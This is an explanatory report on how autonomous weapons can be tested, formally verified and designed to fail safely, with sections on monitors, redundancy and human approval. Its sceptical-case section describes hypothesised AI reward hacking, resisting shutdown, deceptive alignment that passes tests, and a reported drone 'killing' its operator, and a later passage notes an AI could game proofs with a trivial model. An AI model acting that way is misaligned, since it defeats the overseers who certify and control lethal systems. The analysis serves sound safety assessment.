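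Simulation makes 30,000 trials feasible, but the results apply only to the simulated world. If the programmers did not think to include smoke reflecting off wet roads, no number of simulated attacks will show how the weapon responds to it. Live trials are also limited because testers cannot put real civilians in front of an armed weapon, so they have to use dummies or actors, or disarm the weapon.

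### Partial remedies

Testers can reduce these problems by working in stages. They might start with recorded images, then use simulation, then fly the weapon over a test range with the warhead removed, before allowing limited use. In the later stages, the weapon could record what it would have attacked, and people could check each choice before anyone trusted it to fire. Kalra and Paddock recommend a similar approach for cars, with pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

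Testers can also use live flights to check a simulator's accuracy. They would use the simulator to predict the results of a few hundred flights, then carry out the flights and compare. Large differences would show that the simulator was wrong, but agreement would be less conclusive because a few hundred flights would probably miss a situation that occurs once in 10,000 flights.

A hostile test team, whose job is to make the weapon fail, can find rare faults much faster than random trials. The team can try decoys, odd angles and bad weather, or blank out the vehicle, as Shaya did, to see whether the software is relying on the wrong thing. Alblas and colleagues are developing a tool that groups a recognition system's errors and describes what the pictures in each group have in common, such as snow. It worked better on dog breeds than on military vehicles and is not ready to replace human inspectors.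 It is encouraging if a hostile team finds no faults, but its results cannot give a failure rate because the team picks the hardest cases.

Narrowing the operating conditions helps more directly because it reduces what the trials have to cover. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that in 2026 a Swedish drone chose and struck its own target but relied on a map that people had drawn. Certifying a weapon for one mapped area in clear weather is much easier than certifying it for a whole country, but the certificate holds only if the army keeps the weapon within those limits.

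Monitoring weapons in service can provide data on far more engagements than trials can. If armies record every engagement and look for errors, they can notice that accuracy is falling and withdraw the weapon. But people may die before the armies find the errors, and a drone without a radio link may send back no evidence.

Testers can combine all these methods and supplement them with mathematical proof for parts of the software. But Littlewood and Strigini found that adding a good record with similar products to a long test without failures justifies only modestly more confidence. For a weapon, the combination could make a claim of 1 in 1,000 believable within narrow conditions, but not a claim of 1 in a million across a whole war.

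### The sceptical case

Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, go further and argue that people cannot reliably control these weapons, however rigorously they test them. The paper responds to a draft text from the UN talks on autonomous weapons and pairs nine risks with assumptions the authors think are false.

Three of the risks concern what testers can know. Nobody fully understands how a trained network reaches its decisions, so testers cannot tell from good results what it will do next. They cannot measure behaviour they have not thought of. The network's accuracy also falls as the war changes, for example when an army adopts new uniforms.

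The other six concern what the software pursues. One is that it does not understand human values. In reward hacking, it scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was for. The paper's example is a system that has to reduce the sound of gunfire and attacks fireworks and building sites. In specification gaming, which overlaps with reward hacking, the system finds a loophole in its rules. Goal misgeneralisation means that it learns a different goal from the intended one, and the difference appears only in a new setting. A system with a "stop button problem" resists being shut down because that would prevent it from finishing its task. A system with deceptive alignment behaves well during testing and differently afterwards.

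The scenarios are invented, and the paper does not measure how likely any of them is. Several also depend on a weapon that keeps adapting after release, which an army could prevent by freezing the software before launch. But the general point about unforeseen behaviour is sound and matches the older results on software, since a long record without failures cannot rule out a rare failure that nobody imagined.

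Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, had already answered arguments of this kind. In June 2023 newspapers reported that an AI drone had "killed" its operator in a US Air Force simulation because the operator kept stopping it from attacking. The Air Force denied running such a simulation, and the colonel who told the story said it was a thought experiment. Wood, who studies the ethics of war, argued that even if the story had been true, the test would have succeeded, because it would have found a dangerous fault before anyone used the weapon. In Wood's view, the designers should then have fixed the fault or, if they could not make the risk acceptable, abandoned the project.

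Wood also warns that punishing developers for failed tests encourages them to hide failures. If the makers of the F-22 had known that its computers would crash at the International Date Line and had feared an outcry, they could have kept the aircraft away from the line and said nothing. This is a good reason not to treat every failed test as an argument for a ban, but it does not justify accepting a weapon because its tests found no failures. Wood concedes that testing is never complete, since enemies keep looking for new ways to make weapons fail.

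#### Recognition software and general AI agents

Wood's answer works well for reward hacking, which often shows up in a simulator, but badly for deceptive alignment, because a system that behaves well only under test would pass. How much this matters depends on the kind of AI in the weapon. Recognition software takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "tank". Most risks that concern goals require something like a general AI agent, which makes plans and takes many steps towards a goal.

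| Risk | Today's recognition software | General AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Behaviour nobody thought to measure | Yes, with unfamiliar pictures | Yes, and the agent can also take unfamiliar actions |
| Degradation as the war changes | Yes | Yes |
| No understanding of human values | Yes, so people must make those judgements | Possibly, and an agent that understands them may still not follow them |
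| Reward hacking and specification gaming | Only in training, through shortcuts such as the background | Yes |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Only loosely, when a shortcut fails in a new place | Yes |
| Resisting shutdown | No, though a fault or a lost radio link can prevent a stop | Yes |
| Deceptive alignment | No | Yes |

Some weapons would have features from both columns. A drone that learned to dogfight by earning points in a simulator has a narrow task, but it could still exploit a flaw in the scoring.

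The main dangers for recognition software are unfamiliar scenes, hidden shortcuts and enemy tricks, and testers know how to look for all of them. An agent that can tell a test from a battle is harder to certify, because the 3/*n* rule assumes that the weapon behaves the same way in both. Even 30,000 trials without a failure might show only how such an agent behaves when it recognises a trial.

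## What can formal verification prove about a weapon?

Formal verification can rule out failures that trials would miss, but engineers first have to describe the weapon's behaviour as a mathematical model and write the requirement as a precise statement. They can do this for a rule such as "never release a bomb outside this area" and for some statements about neural networks, but nobody has done it for "never attack a civilian".

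### From a model to a proof

Suppose the makers of a drone want to prove that it never releases a bomb outside an approved area or after a time limit. They start with a model of the control program's possible states and the steps between them. In each step, the program reads an estimated position and a clock, then turns the release signal on or off.

They then state the property that whenever the release signal is on, the estimated position is inside the area and the clock is below the limit.

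One way to prove this is model checking, in which a computer checks every state the model can reach. Another is induction, which shows that the property is true at the start and that no step can make it false. The drone starts with the signal off, so the property is true at the start. If the program turns the signal on only after checking the position and the clock in that same step, and otherwise turns it off, the property stays true after every step, whatever the inputs.

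Suppose a programmer made the drone check its position only once, at the start of an attack. A gust could then carry the drone over the boundary with the signal still on. The induction would fail at that step, and a model checker would print the sequence of events that broke the rule. A test would find the error only if it included such a gust.

The property so far concerns the signal, not where the bomb lands. Suppose the position estimate is never wrong by more than 20 metres, and the bomb never lands more than 300 metres from the point of release. The bomb then lands at most 320 metres from the estimated position. If the program allows release only when the estimate is at least 320 metres inside the boundary of the approved area, the bomb always lands in that area.

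That conclusion is only as good as the two distances. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, note that formal verification gives certainty "subject to certain assumptions". The drone's makers would need at least these:

| Assumption | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The position estimate is within 20 metres of the truth | An enemy sends false satellite signals |
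| The area in the computer is the one people meant | Somebody enters the wrong coordinates |
| The clock keeps correct time | It resets when the computer restarts |
| The bomb falls as the model predicts | A fin jams, or the wind is stronger than the model allows |
| The release mechanism opens only on the signal | A worn part gives way |
| No other program can turn the signal on | Faulty or hostile software overwrites the computer's memory |

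Engineers have to support most of these with tests and inspections. The last one is different, because they can prove much of it too.

### Verified software on an unmanned helicopter

The best-known demonstration comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. In 2013 DARPA hired professional hackers to attack the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. They gained enough control that they could have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*.

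Boeing's engineers then rearranged the software on the helicopter's mission computer around seL4, a microkernel of about 10,000 lines of code. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory and devices. seL4's developers proved that the code does only what its specification allows, and that no program running on it can change data without permission. A computer checked every step of these proofs. The engineers put the camera software, which they did not trust, in its own compartment.

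In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot aboard while hostile camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The hackers had all the code and documentation, and the project had given them full control of the camera's compartment. They disrupted some subsystems but could not affect the safety of the flight. DARPA (2025) reports that parts of the US government and of the defence and commercial industries have since adopted the programme's tools.

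Most of the helicopter's software had not been formally verified. The proofs covered the kernel, its configuration and some of the code that passes messages between compartments, and the argument from there to the security of the whole aircraft was informal. The hackers could also still send false data from the camera. On an armed drone, seL4 could prevent a hacked camera from turning on the release signal, but the camera could still report a bus as a tank.

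### Proving what an autonomous agent will choose

In *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016), Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues apply model checking to a machine's ethical choices. They separate the decision-making from the sensors and motors and give it to a "rational agent", a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. In one example, an unmanned aircraft has to choose where to make an emergency landing. People rank the harms to avoid, and the model checker confirms that the agent always picks the best available plan according to that ranking and its own beliefs.

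Engineers could prove in the same way that a weapon's control software never triggers an attack while its recognition software labels anything within the blast radius as an ambulance. The theorem would still be true if the recognition software labelled an ambulance as an army truck and the weapon attacked it.

Such a proof is still useful because it rules out the possibility that the weapon had the right information but broke its own rule. After an accident, investigators could therefore concentrate on what the weapon perceived. But the method needs decisions to be written as explicit plans, and a neural network that has learned to make decisions contains no list of beliefs for a model checker to work through.

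### Proofs about neural networks

UNIDIR's 2016 statement that nobody could formally prove the behaviour of learned systems was nearly right at the time. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), researchers had done so only for networks with 10 to 20 hidden nodes. Within months, Katz, Barrett and colleagues did it for much larger networks. UNIDIR also objected that learned systems are random. Training usually involves chance, but a finished recognition network is normally a fixed formula that gives the same output for the same input.

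Katz and colleagues studied an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that gives unmanned aircraft turning instructions to avoid collisions. Its developers wanted to replace a table of more than two gigabytes with 45 small neural networks. Each network has 300 hidden nodes and takes in five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five instructions, which are to carry on, turn weakly left or right, or turn strongly left or right.

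Each hidden node multiplies its inputs by different weights and adds them up, then passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. For any one combination of "positive" and "zero" nodes, the network reduces to linear equations, which computers solve easily. But 300 nodes allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many to try one by one. The Reluplex program searches for an input that would violate the property, ruling out huge groups of combinations at once. If it rules them all out, the property holds for every input in the range.

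The program took just under eight hours to prove that 42 of the networks never advise carrying on in one type of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead. Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out a fault in an encounter that was not simulated. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. In one network they found an input for which the advice differed from the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

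These programs have since become much faster. In an annual competition, three of them settled all 186 combinations of ACAS Xu network and property, with a limit of about two minutes for each. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found violations in the other 47, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

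None of the ten properties guarantees that the aircraft will not collide. That depends on a series of instructions and on how both aircraft move between them. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed this loop of instructions and movement in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* and found situations in which the networks' advice led to collisions. A proof can include the loop, at least for small networks. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) reports such proofs, each taking about 20 minutes, for two networks of a similar system that tells aircraft to climb or descend. It also reports counterexamples for other networks.

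#### Larger networks

An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Image-recognition networks need far more, and one of them, VGG-16, has 138 million. In the 2026 competition, the winning program proved all 18 properties it was given for VGG-16. But no program proved any of the 45 properties set for three networks that recognise traffic signs, and the winner found violations of 36 of them. Two of these networks had scored above 95 per cent in ordinary tests on German signs. The language models behind many general AI agents are often more than a thousand times the size of VGG-16.

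The verification programs also have errors. In the main part of the competition, the organisers counted one answer from the winner and 94 from another program as incorrect. Katz and colleagues had warned that they couldn't guarantee their own program's results because of rounding in computer arithmetic. A separate program can check each step of the seL4 proof. Most of the competition's results have no record of proof steps to check, although Ladner and colleagues hope to require one eventually.

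### What local robustness means

Most proofs about image recognition concern a property called local robustness. A network is locally robust at a picture *x*, for a distance ε, if it gives every input within distance ε of *x* the same label as *x*. The distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel value. On the common scale from 0 to 255, an ε of 2 allows each value to change by at most 2, which a person would hardly notice.

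This matters because an enemy can sometimes change a network's answer with alterations that small. However, local robustness shows only that the label is stable, so somebody still has to establish that the label for *x* is right. A network that labels every picture "tank" is locally robust at every picture and for every ε, but a weapon that used it to identify tanks to attack would also attack every ambulance.

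Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly and for which a program has also proved local robustness. One network in the competition labelled 84 per cent of a standard set of small photographs correctly, but its certified accuracy for an ε of 2 was 66 per cent. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8, labelled only 57 per cent correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35 per cent. Training a network to be more robust can thus make it less accurate. These percentages come from a sample of pictures, so they have the usual limits of statistical testing.

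The proof does not cover pictures unlike *x*. Many pixel values change by far more than 2 if the same tank appears from another side, in snow or a few pixels further to the left, and so do those under a stripe of paint. An army could prove local robustness for every picture it owns and still not know how the system would classify objects on a street missing from those pictures.

Some properties do describe physical changes. In one competition task, a network has to keep labelling an indoor object correctly as the camera moves. The best programs proved this for 93 of 100 cases, but the movements were only around a hundredth of a millimetre. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers that distance in less than a millionth of a second. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, called neural-network verification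 an open problem, and the 2026 report repeats that judgement.

### Requirements without a formula

Someone also has to write down the property to be proved, and better programs and faster computers would not remove that obstacle. Engineers can define a near-collision as two aircraft coming within a certain distance of each other. The main terms in the law of war have no such measurable definition. The law defines civilians roughly as people who do not belong to armed forces, and withdraws their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Lawyers disagree about when that participation starts and ends.

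"Excessive" harm is harder still to specify. A programmer could write a rule that forbids an attack if expected civilian deaths exceed *k* times the military value of the target, and engineers could then prove that the weapon always obeys the rule. But somebody would have to choose *k* and a scale of military value, and the proof would be valid even if those choices were inhumane.

Engineers can prove that a weapon will never attack anything its recognition software labels civilian, because the rule depends on a label the weapon can compute. The proof doesn't cover the mistake people fear most, which is an attack on a civilian the software has mislabeled.

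Even specialists working on a purely technical problem can choose the wrong property to verify. One of the ten properties for ACAS Xu was that "carry on" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Katz and colleagues found that 35 networks violated it. The developers then decided the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks were meant to favour the instruction they had given before. In effect, the developers rejected the requirement, and they could do so because they knew what good advice looked like. Commanders and lawyers would often disagree about what a weapon should do.

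### Can narrower limits stand in for the law?

Supporters of verification can reply that a weapon need not identify civilians if people send it only where there are none. A commander would judge that a stretch of sea will be free of other ships for the next 15 minutes, and the control software would provably keep every attack within that area and time. Engineers could add a maximum number of shots, or a rule against attacking anything slower than a missile. A small monitor could enforce these limits during operation.

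The strongest point in favour of this approach is that the proof need not cover the recognition software. If that software can only request a weapon release, and verified control logic grants or refuses the request, the limits hold however badly the software performs. They would hold even for an AI agent that behaved well in trials and differently in battle, provided it could not trigger the release mechanism another way or falsify the position data.

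Time limits also reduce the risk that the commander's judgement goes out of date. Suppose civilians enter an area at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that at least one arrives within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/10). That is about 2.5 per cent for a weapon active for 15 minutes and 63 per cent for one active for ten hours.

In a town, however, civilians are already inside the area. An area limit does not help a weapon distinguish between two people on the same street, and a limit tight enough to exclude every civilian might exclude every target too. A proof that the software stays within the limit also does not show that the limit is sensible, because the proof could hold for an area of one square kilometre or of ten thousand.

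Limits of this kind would not have prevented several of the known disasters. The missiles that struck the school at Minab in 2026 hit a site that people had approved, and so did the bombs that fell on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Verification could have helped more with the Patriot that shot down an American F/A-18 in 2003, but only if engineers had thought to specify that the battery must never launch a missile without a separate command to fire. A model checker would then have found that in auto-fire mode, with a false missile track on the screen, switching from standby to ready was enough to launch one.

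Narrow limits are therefore a good substitute for legal judgement at sea, in closed airspace and in last-second missile defence, as long as the weapon's position data are reliable, but they are a poor substitute wherever fighters and civilians mix.

### Proofs written by AI

Proofs used to take so much work that engineers reserved them for small, critical programs. The F-35 fighter has about 2,400 times as many lines of code as seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel. But AI systems now write machine-checked proofs, which is reducing the work. An army that updates its drones every month could have an AI system repair the proofs after each update, which is more practical than repeating 30,000 trials.

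AI can also write the verification programs. Over two months, two researchers had the coding tool Claude Code write Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition. It scored 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344, and none of its answers in the main part counted as incorrect.

People don't have to trust an AI that writes a machine-checked proof, because a separate, much simpler program checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is wrong. But this check does not establish whether the theorem is useful. An AI asked to prove that a drone never drops a bomb outside its area could succeed by using a model in which the drone never moves. If the AI also wrote the property to be proved, it could leave out the time limit, and the checker would still accept the proof. People therefore still have to check that the model matches the real weapon and that the property is the one they want the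 weapon to have.

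## Can an autonomous weapon be built to fail safely?

Testing and proof miss some failures, so engineers also plan for what a weapon does when it fails. Fault tolerance lets a system keep working or stop safely after a failure. It is easier to build into a drone that can hold its fire than into a gun that has seconds to stop a missile, because if the gun stops working, the missile may kill people on its own side.

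### Redundancy and voting

The usual way to keep a system working is to give it several channels, each with its own sensor and computer, and follow the majority. Suppose three channels each decide whether an object is a target, and each is independently wrong with probability *p*. The majority is wrong if two or three channels are wrong, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If each channel is wrong 1 time in 100, the majority is wrong about 3 times in 10,000.

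That result requires the channels to fail independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a shared cause, such as smoke that blinds all three sensors. The shared cause alone would make the majority wrong 10 times in 10,000, and independent failures would bring the total to about 12. Adding two more channels would only reduce the total to about 10, because the smoke would blind them too.

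Voting can also make a poor system worse. If each of three channels gets a yes-or-no decision wrong 60 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong about 65 per cent of the time. Installing three copies of recognition software therefore cannot make up for very poor performance in unfamiliar terrain.

An army could instead require all three channels to agree before the weapon fires. If each channel independently mistakes a harmless object for a target 1 time in 100, all three do so 1 time in a million. But if each channel also misses 1 real target in 100, the weapon misses about 3 in 100. And if a tenth of each channel's false alarms have a cause that affects all three channels, the chance of a wrongful attack rises to about 1 in 1,000. No voting rule can correct an error that every channel makes, and *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) makes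 this point about systems that combine several object detectors.

### Do separate designs fail separately?

Identical copies protect against worn parts but not against design errors, which every copy shares. Engineers have therefore tried having separate teams write their own versions of the same program and using the result that most versions produce.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a well-tested reference program.

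Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some of the programmers had made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points lay on a straight line, they tested for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line.

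The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting could be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, found that when the permitted failure rate is extremely low, tests cannot establish that program versions fail independently.

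AI systems make it easy to produce many versions, but they repeat one another's mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the 1986 task to AI coding agents from several companies and obtained 48 working programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the failing programs, in all three languages and from several of the agents, used the wrong circle in a geometric test. None of the working programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any input.

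Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 in a million for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. The worst group of three still failed 419 times, so voting removed the unusual errors more effectively than the common ones.

#### Neural networks with the same blind spots

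Neural networks trained for the same task also tend to fail on the same pictures. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help…?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained networks with different designs on separate data. The correlation between their errors was still close to 0.6, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the networks always fail together. At that correlation, two networks that each fail 1 time in 100 would fail together about 60 times in 10,000, compared with once if their errors were independent.

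Networks that received different views of an object, as a stand-in for different sensors, made errors that were less correlated but still not independent. Training the networks to make different errors could remove the correlation, but it made each network less accurate. The experiments were small and used simple pictures, such as handwritten characters, so the figure of 0.6 may not apply to a weapon.

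Larger models have the same weakness. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, asked 17 models questions about photographs and found that their combined votes were worth fewer than three independent voters. On 2.5 per cent of the questions in one test, the most accurate model was usually right but the majority outvoted it. An army would probably gain more from combining a camera with a radar than from adding a third program to analyse the same camera image.

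#### Redundancy as a cause of accidents

UNIDIR goes further and argues, as Perrow did, that redundancy can itself cause accidents. A backup adds parts that can interact in unexpected ways and makes it harder for operators to see what is happening. People may also take more risks because they trust the backup. A commander who believes that three channels make a weapon safe might send it into a town where they would not have sent a weapon with one.

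A standby step that the Army added to the Patriot as a safeguard contributed to a shootdown in 2003, which supports the argument about hidden interactions. That argument shows that backups have drawbacks, but whether they do more harm than good depends on the design. A simple backup with few connections to the rest of the weapon avoids much of the problem.

### Monitors that override the main system

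A runtime monitor is a backup that lets a complex system operate until it is about to cross a limit, then overrides it with a simple action that engineers trust. The monitor only has to detect the limit and trigger the fallback, so engineers can test it thoroughly or prove it correct. Because it does not do the main system's job, it is also less likely to repeat that system's mistakes.

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) works this way, except that the complex system it overrides is the pilot. The software predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot has almost no time left to avoid the ground, the software rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it up. It does this without any action from the pilot, but the pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog.

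Pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns, become disoriented or fixate on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground caused 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop Auto GCAS, credits the system with 12 saves and 13 surviving pilots (*Auto GCAS*). Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes the rescue of a foreign trainee who had passed out in an F-16. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* reports that the system has saved 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The US Navy plans to fit the system to its F/A-18E/F fighters, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

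The count comes from the system's developers and users, but an aircraft that recovers while its pilot is unconscious is unusually clear evidence. The task also suits a monitor very well, because the software can calculate the distance to the ground and pulling up is nearly always the right response. The Air Force required the system to act only when the aircraft would otherwise crash, as Air Combat Command explains. Pilots would be tempted to switch off a monitor that often interrupted attacks for no reason.

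A weapon's monitor can do the same for anything it can measure, such as position, time or the number of shots, but not for a rule that depends on who is a fighter. C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at military bases, already protects friendly aircraft this way. It automatically marks a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each one, as Scharre describes.

The monitor also needs data from a source that won't fail when the main system's does. If both rely on satellite navigation, an enemy who transmits false signals can divert the weapon to the wrong place and cause the monitor to approve the attack. A second source, such as motion sensors that track how far the weapon has travelled since launch, would make this harder, although the sensors' errors grow during a long flight.

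### What is a weapon's safe state?

A monitor needs a safe state to switch the system to, meaning a condition in which the system does no harm. Some machines have a much better safe state than others.

Railway signals have an obvious safe state. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish system that ran two separate programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if the programs disagreed, without having to determine which was wrong. The Airbus A310 also used two programs to control its flaps. If they kept disagreeing, the automatic control disconnected, because the crew could still land without it.

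A car can usually stop at the roadside, but an airliner has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, so its fallback must do much of what the normal system does. Garmin's Autoland, for example, lands a small aircraft by itself if the pilot cannot. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded use in a real emergency, which succeeded. One success is encouraging but is little evidence of how often the system would fail.

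A loitering drone can hold its fire when its redundant channels disagree, but it still has to go somewhere with an explosive aboard. Designers could make it return to base, or disarm itself and come down in an area chosen before launch. Once the drone has released a missile, it can no longer hold fire unless the missile can break off its attack.

A ship under missile attack has no comparable safe state. If its gun holds fire, the missile may hit the ship, and if the gun fires at a false alarm, it may hit an airliner. Which error is worse depends on what else the contact could be. Suppose that a missile would kill 30 sailors unless the gun fired, and that firing at an aircraft would kill everyone aboard. If the contact is either a missile or an airliner carrying 290 people, firing reduces expected deaths only if the chance of a missile is above about 91 per cent (290/320). If it is either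 a missile or a friendly fighter with a crew of two, the threshold is about 6 per cent (2/32).

The right default when a target is in doubt depends on the circumstances. A captain can set the gun to hold fire near an airline route and to fire automatically during a missile attack far from one. But ships sometimes fight under airline routes, as the Vincennes did against Iranian gunboats. In that situation, better identification and a second layer of defence, such as decoys, would help more than either default.

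### Limiting the damage

Designers can also limit how much harm a weapon does if it picks the wrong targets. Scharre measures this by a weapon's damage potential, the damage it could do before a person can correct the failure. This depends on how hazardous the task is and how long correction takes. A self-driving car is more hazardous in a crowded street than on a closed track, and a bomber more so than a small drone with a pistol. How fast the weapon can attack, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can reach also matter.

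Scharre gives no formula, but if plenty of wrong targets are within reach, the number of wrongful attacks is roughly the rate of attack multiplied by the time until correction, up to the number of shots aboard. Suppose a drone carries 20 small missiles and launches one every ten seconds. If an operator needs a minute to notice a mistake and stop the drone, it makes about six wrongful attacks. Without an operator, it can make 20. If it has to ask for permission again after every two shots, it makes at most two, however slowly the operator reacts.

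| Limit | What it prevents | What an army gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Attacks outside the approved zone | Chasing targets that leave the zone |
| Time | Attacks after conditions on the ground have changed | Long patrols |
| Target type | Attacks on people by a weapon meant for radars or tanks | Attacks on anything else that appears |
| Number of shots | Many repetitions of one mistake | Stopping a large attack without help |
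| Self-deactivation | Harm from a weapon that its users have lost or abandoned | Weapons that lie in wait for weeks |

A simple monitor can enforce most of these limits because they need only a clock, a counter or a position reading. But the limit on target type usually relies on the recognition software that may have failed. Designers can sometimes build this limit into the sensor instead. A seeker that detects only radar signals cannot home in on a person, though it could still attack a civilian ship's radar.

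Self-deactivation is most dependable when it does not rely on any part working. A timer that triggers a disarming device can break, but a weapon that needs battery power to fire can no longer fire at passers-by once the battery runs down. States already apply similar rules to some landmines.

Such limits make the worst case less severe, but they do not make the first mistake less likely. They therefore help most against repeated errors and least with a weapon that carries a single large warhead, which can do all its damage in one attack. They also work only if commanders accept a less militarily useful weapon, and a software limit is easy to relax during a war.

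### The human as the last safeguard

Scharre thinks the best way to limit damage is to require a person to approve each attack, because that person can stop a mistake from being repeated and notice something the designers never considered.

Two cases support this view. On 17 April 1999, an American F-15E crew over Serbia launched a guided weapon at a suspected radar. One crew member steered it using pictures from a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the pictures were clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple, and with three seconds left the crew member steered the weapon into an empty field. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected from clouds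 had caused the false alarm.

Both refusals were possible because the person had more to rely on than the computer's label. The F-15E officer saw the target directly, and Petrov knew something about war that the warning system could not take into account. The Patriot operator who approved the attack on a British jet in 2003 had only the label. The two refusals cannot show how often people prevent accidents.

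#### Over-trust

People who supervise reliable machines tend to stop checking them. In November 2026 an American aviation safety committee warned that relying too much on autopilots and losing practice at flying by hand can contribute to fatal crashes into the ground (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*). So automation can contribute to the same kind of accident that Auto GCAS prevents.

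UNIDIR doubts that teams of people and machines are a sufficient safeguard. It calls the belief that automation simply replaces human work the "substitution myth", because automation often gives people a harder job. They have to understand what the machine is doing well enough to step in when it goes wrong. The danger is greatest when a machine acts without a fresh instruction, it gives its operators little information about what it will do next, and they do not fully understand it. A drone that keeps radio silence meets the first two conditions, and probably the third if it runs on a neural network.

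Air France Flight 447 shows how hard a sudden handover can be. In 2009, ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still flying normally, and the pilots recognised within 11 seconds that they had lost their speed readings. But they then misread the aircraft's behaviour and stalled it, and all 228 people aboard died.

#### Reaction time

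Sometimes a person has no time to intervene. A missile that flies at 300 metres per second and first appears 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds. In that time, an operator would have to notice it, check that it isn't a friendly aircraft and leave the gun enough time to fire. Scharre compares the operator to an inattentive driver in a fast self-driving car, whose steering wheel gives only "the illusion of control".

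Chess offers some evidence that people contribute less when decisions must be made quickly. In the 2010s, teams of people and computers could beat computers alone in slow games, but with only 30 to 60 seconds per move, a person added nothing and might introduce errors. Scharre expected that, as computers improved, people would stop adding value in slower games too. Chess is a poor model of war in other respects, since both players can see the whole board and the rules never change. Petrov's judgement was useful because it drew on knowledge from outside the system.

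#### Lost communications

Supervision from a distance also needs a radio link, which an enemy may jam. A software "kill switch" helps only if the link works and the weapon still responds to commands, as Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* notes. Operators can't physically disable a drone 200 kilometres away, as sailors can a gun on their own ship.

Designers have to decide in advance what a weapon does when it loses contact. Scharre distinguishes three rules. A "fail-safe" weapon attacks only targets that people have already approved. A "fail-dangerous" one may also use limited force to defend itself. A "fail-deadly" one may choose new targets, so jamming it would leave it selecting targets without human supervision.

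The safest rule is for a weapon to attack nothing new once it loses contact with its operators, but an enemy can exploit that rule by jamming the link. This gives armies a reason to let weapons keep choosing targets on their own where supervision is hardest. Scharre suggests a compromise in which a crew in a nearby aircraft or vehicle approves targets over a short-range link that is harder to jam. This puts the crew closer to danger, which is one of the things armies hoped to avoid by using drones.

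#### How much an operator adds

An operator is in effect another channel, so the value of approval depends on how many of the weapon's errors the operator catches. Suppose a weapon proposes a wrong target 10 times in 1,000. An operator who catches 90 per cent of these errors lets through one wrongful attack per 1,000 proposals, while one who catches 10 per cent lets through nine.

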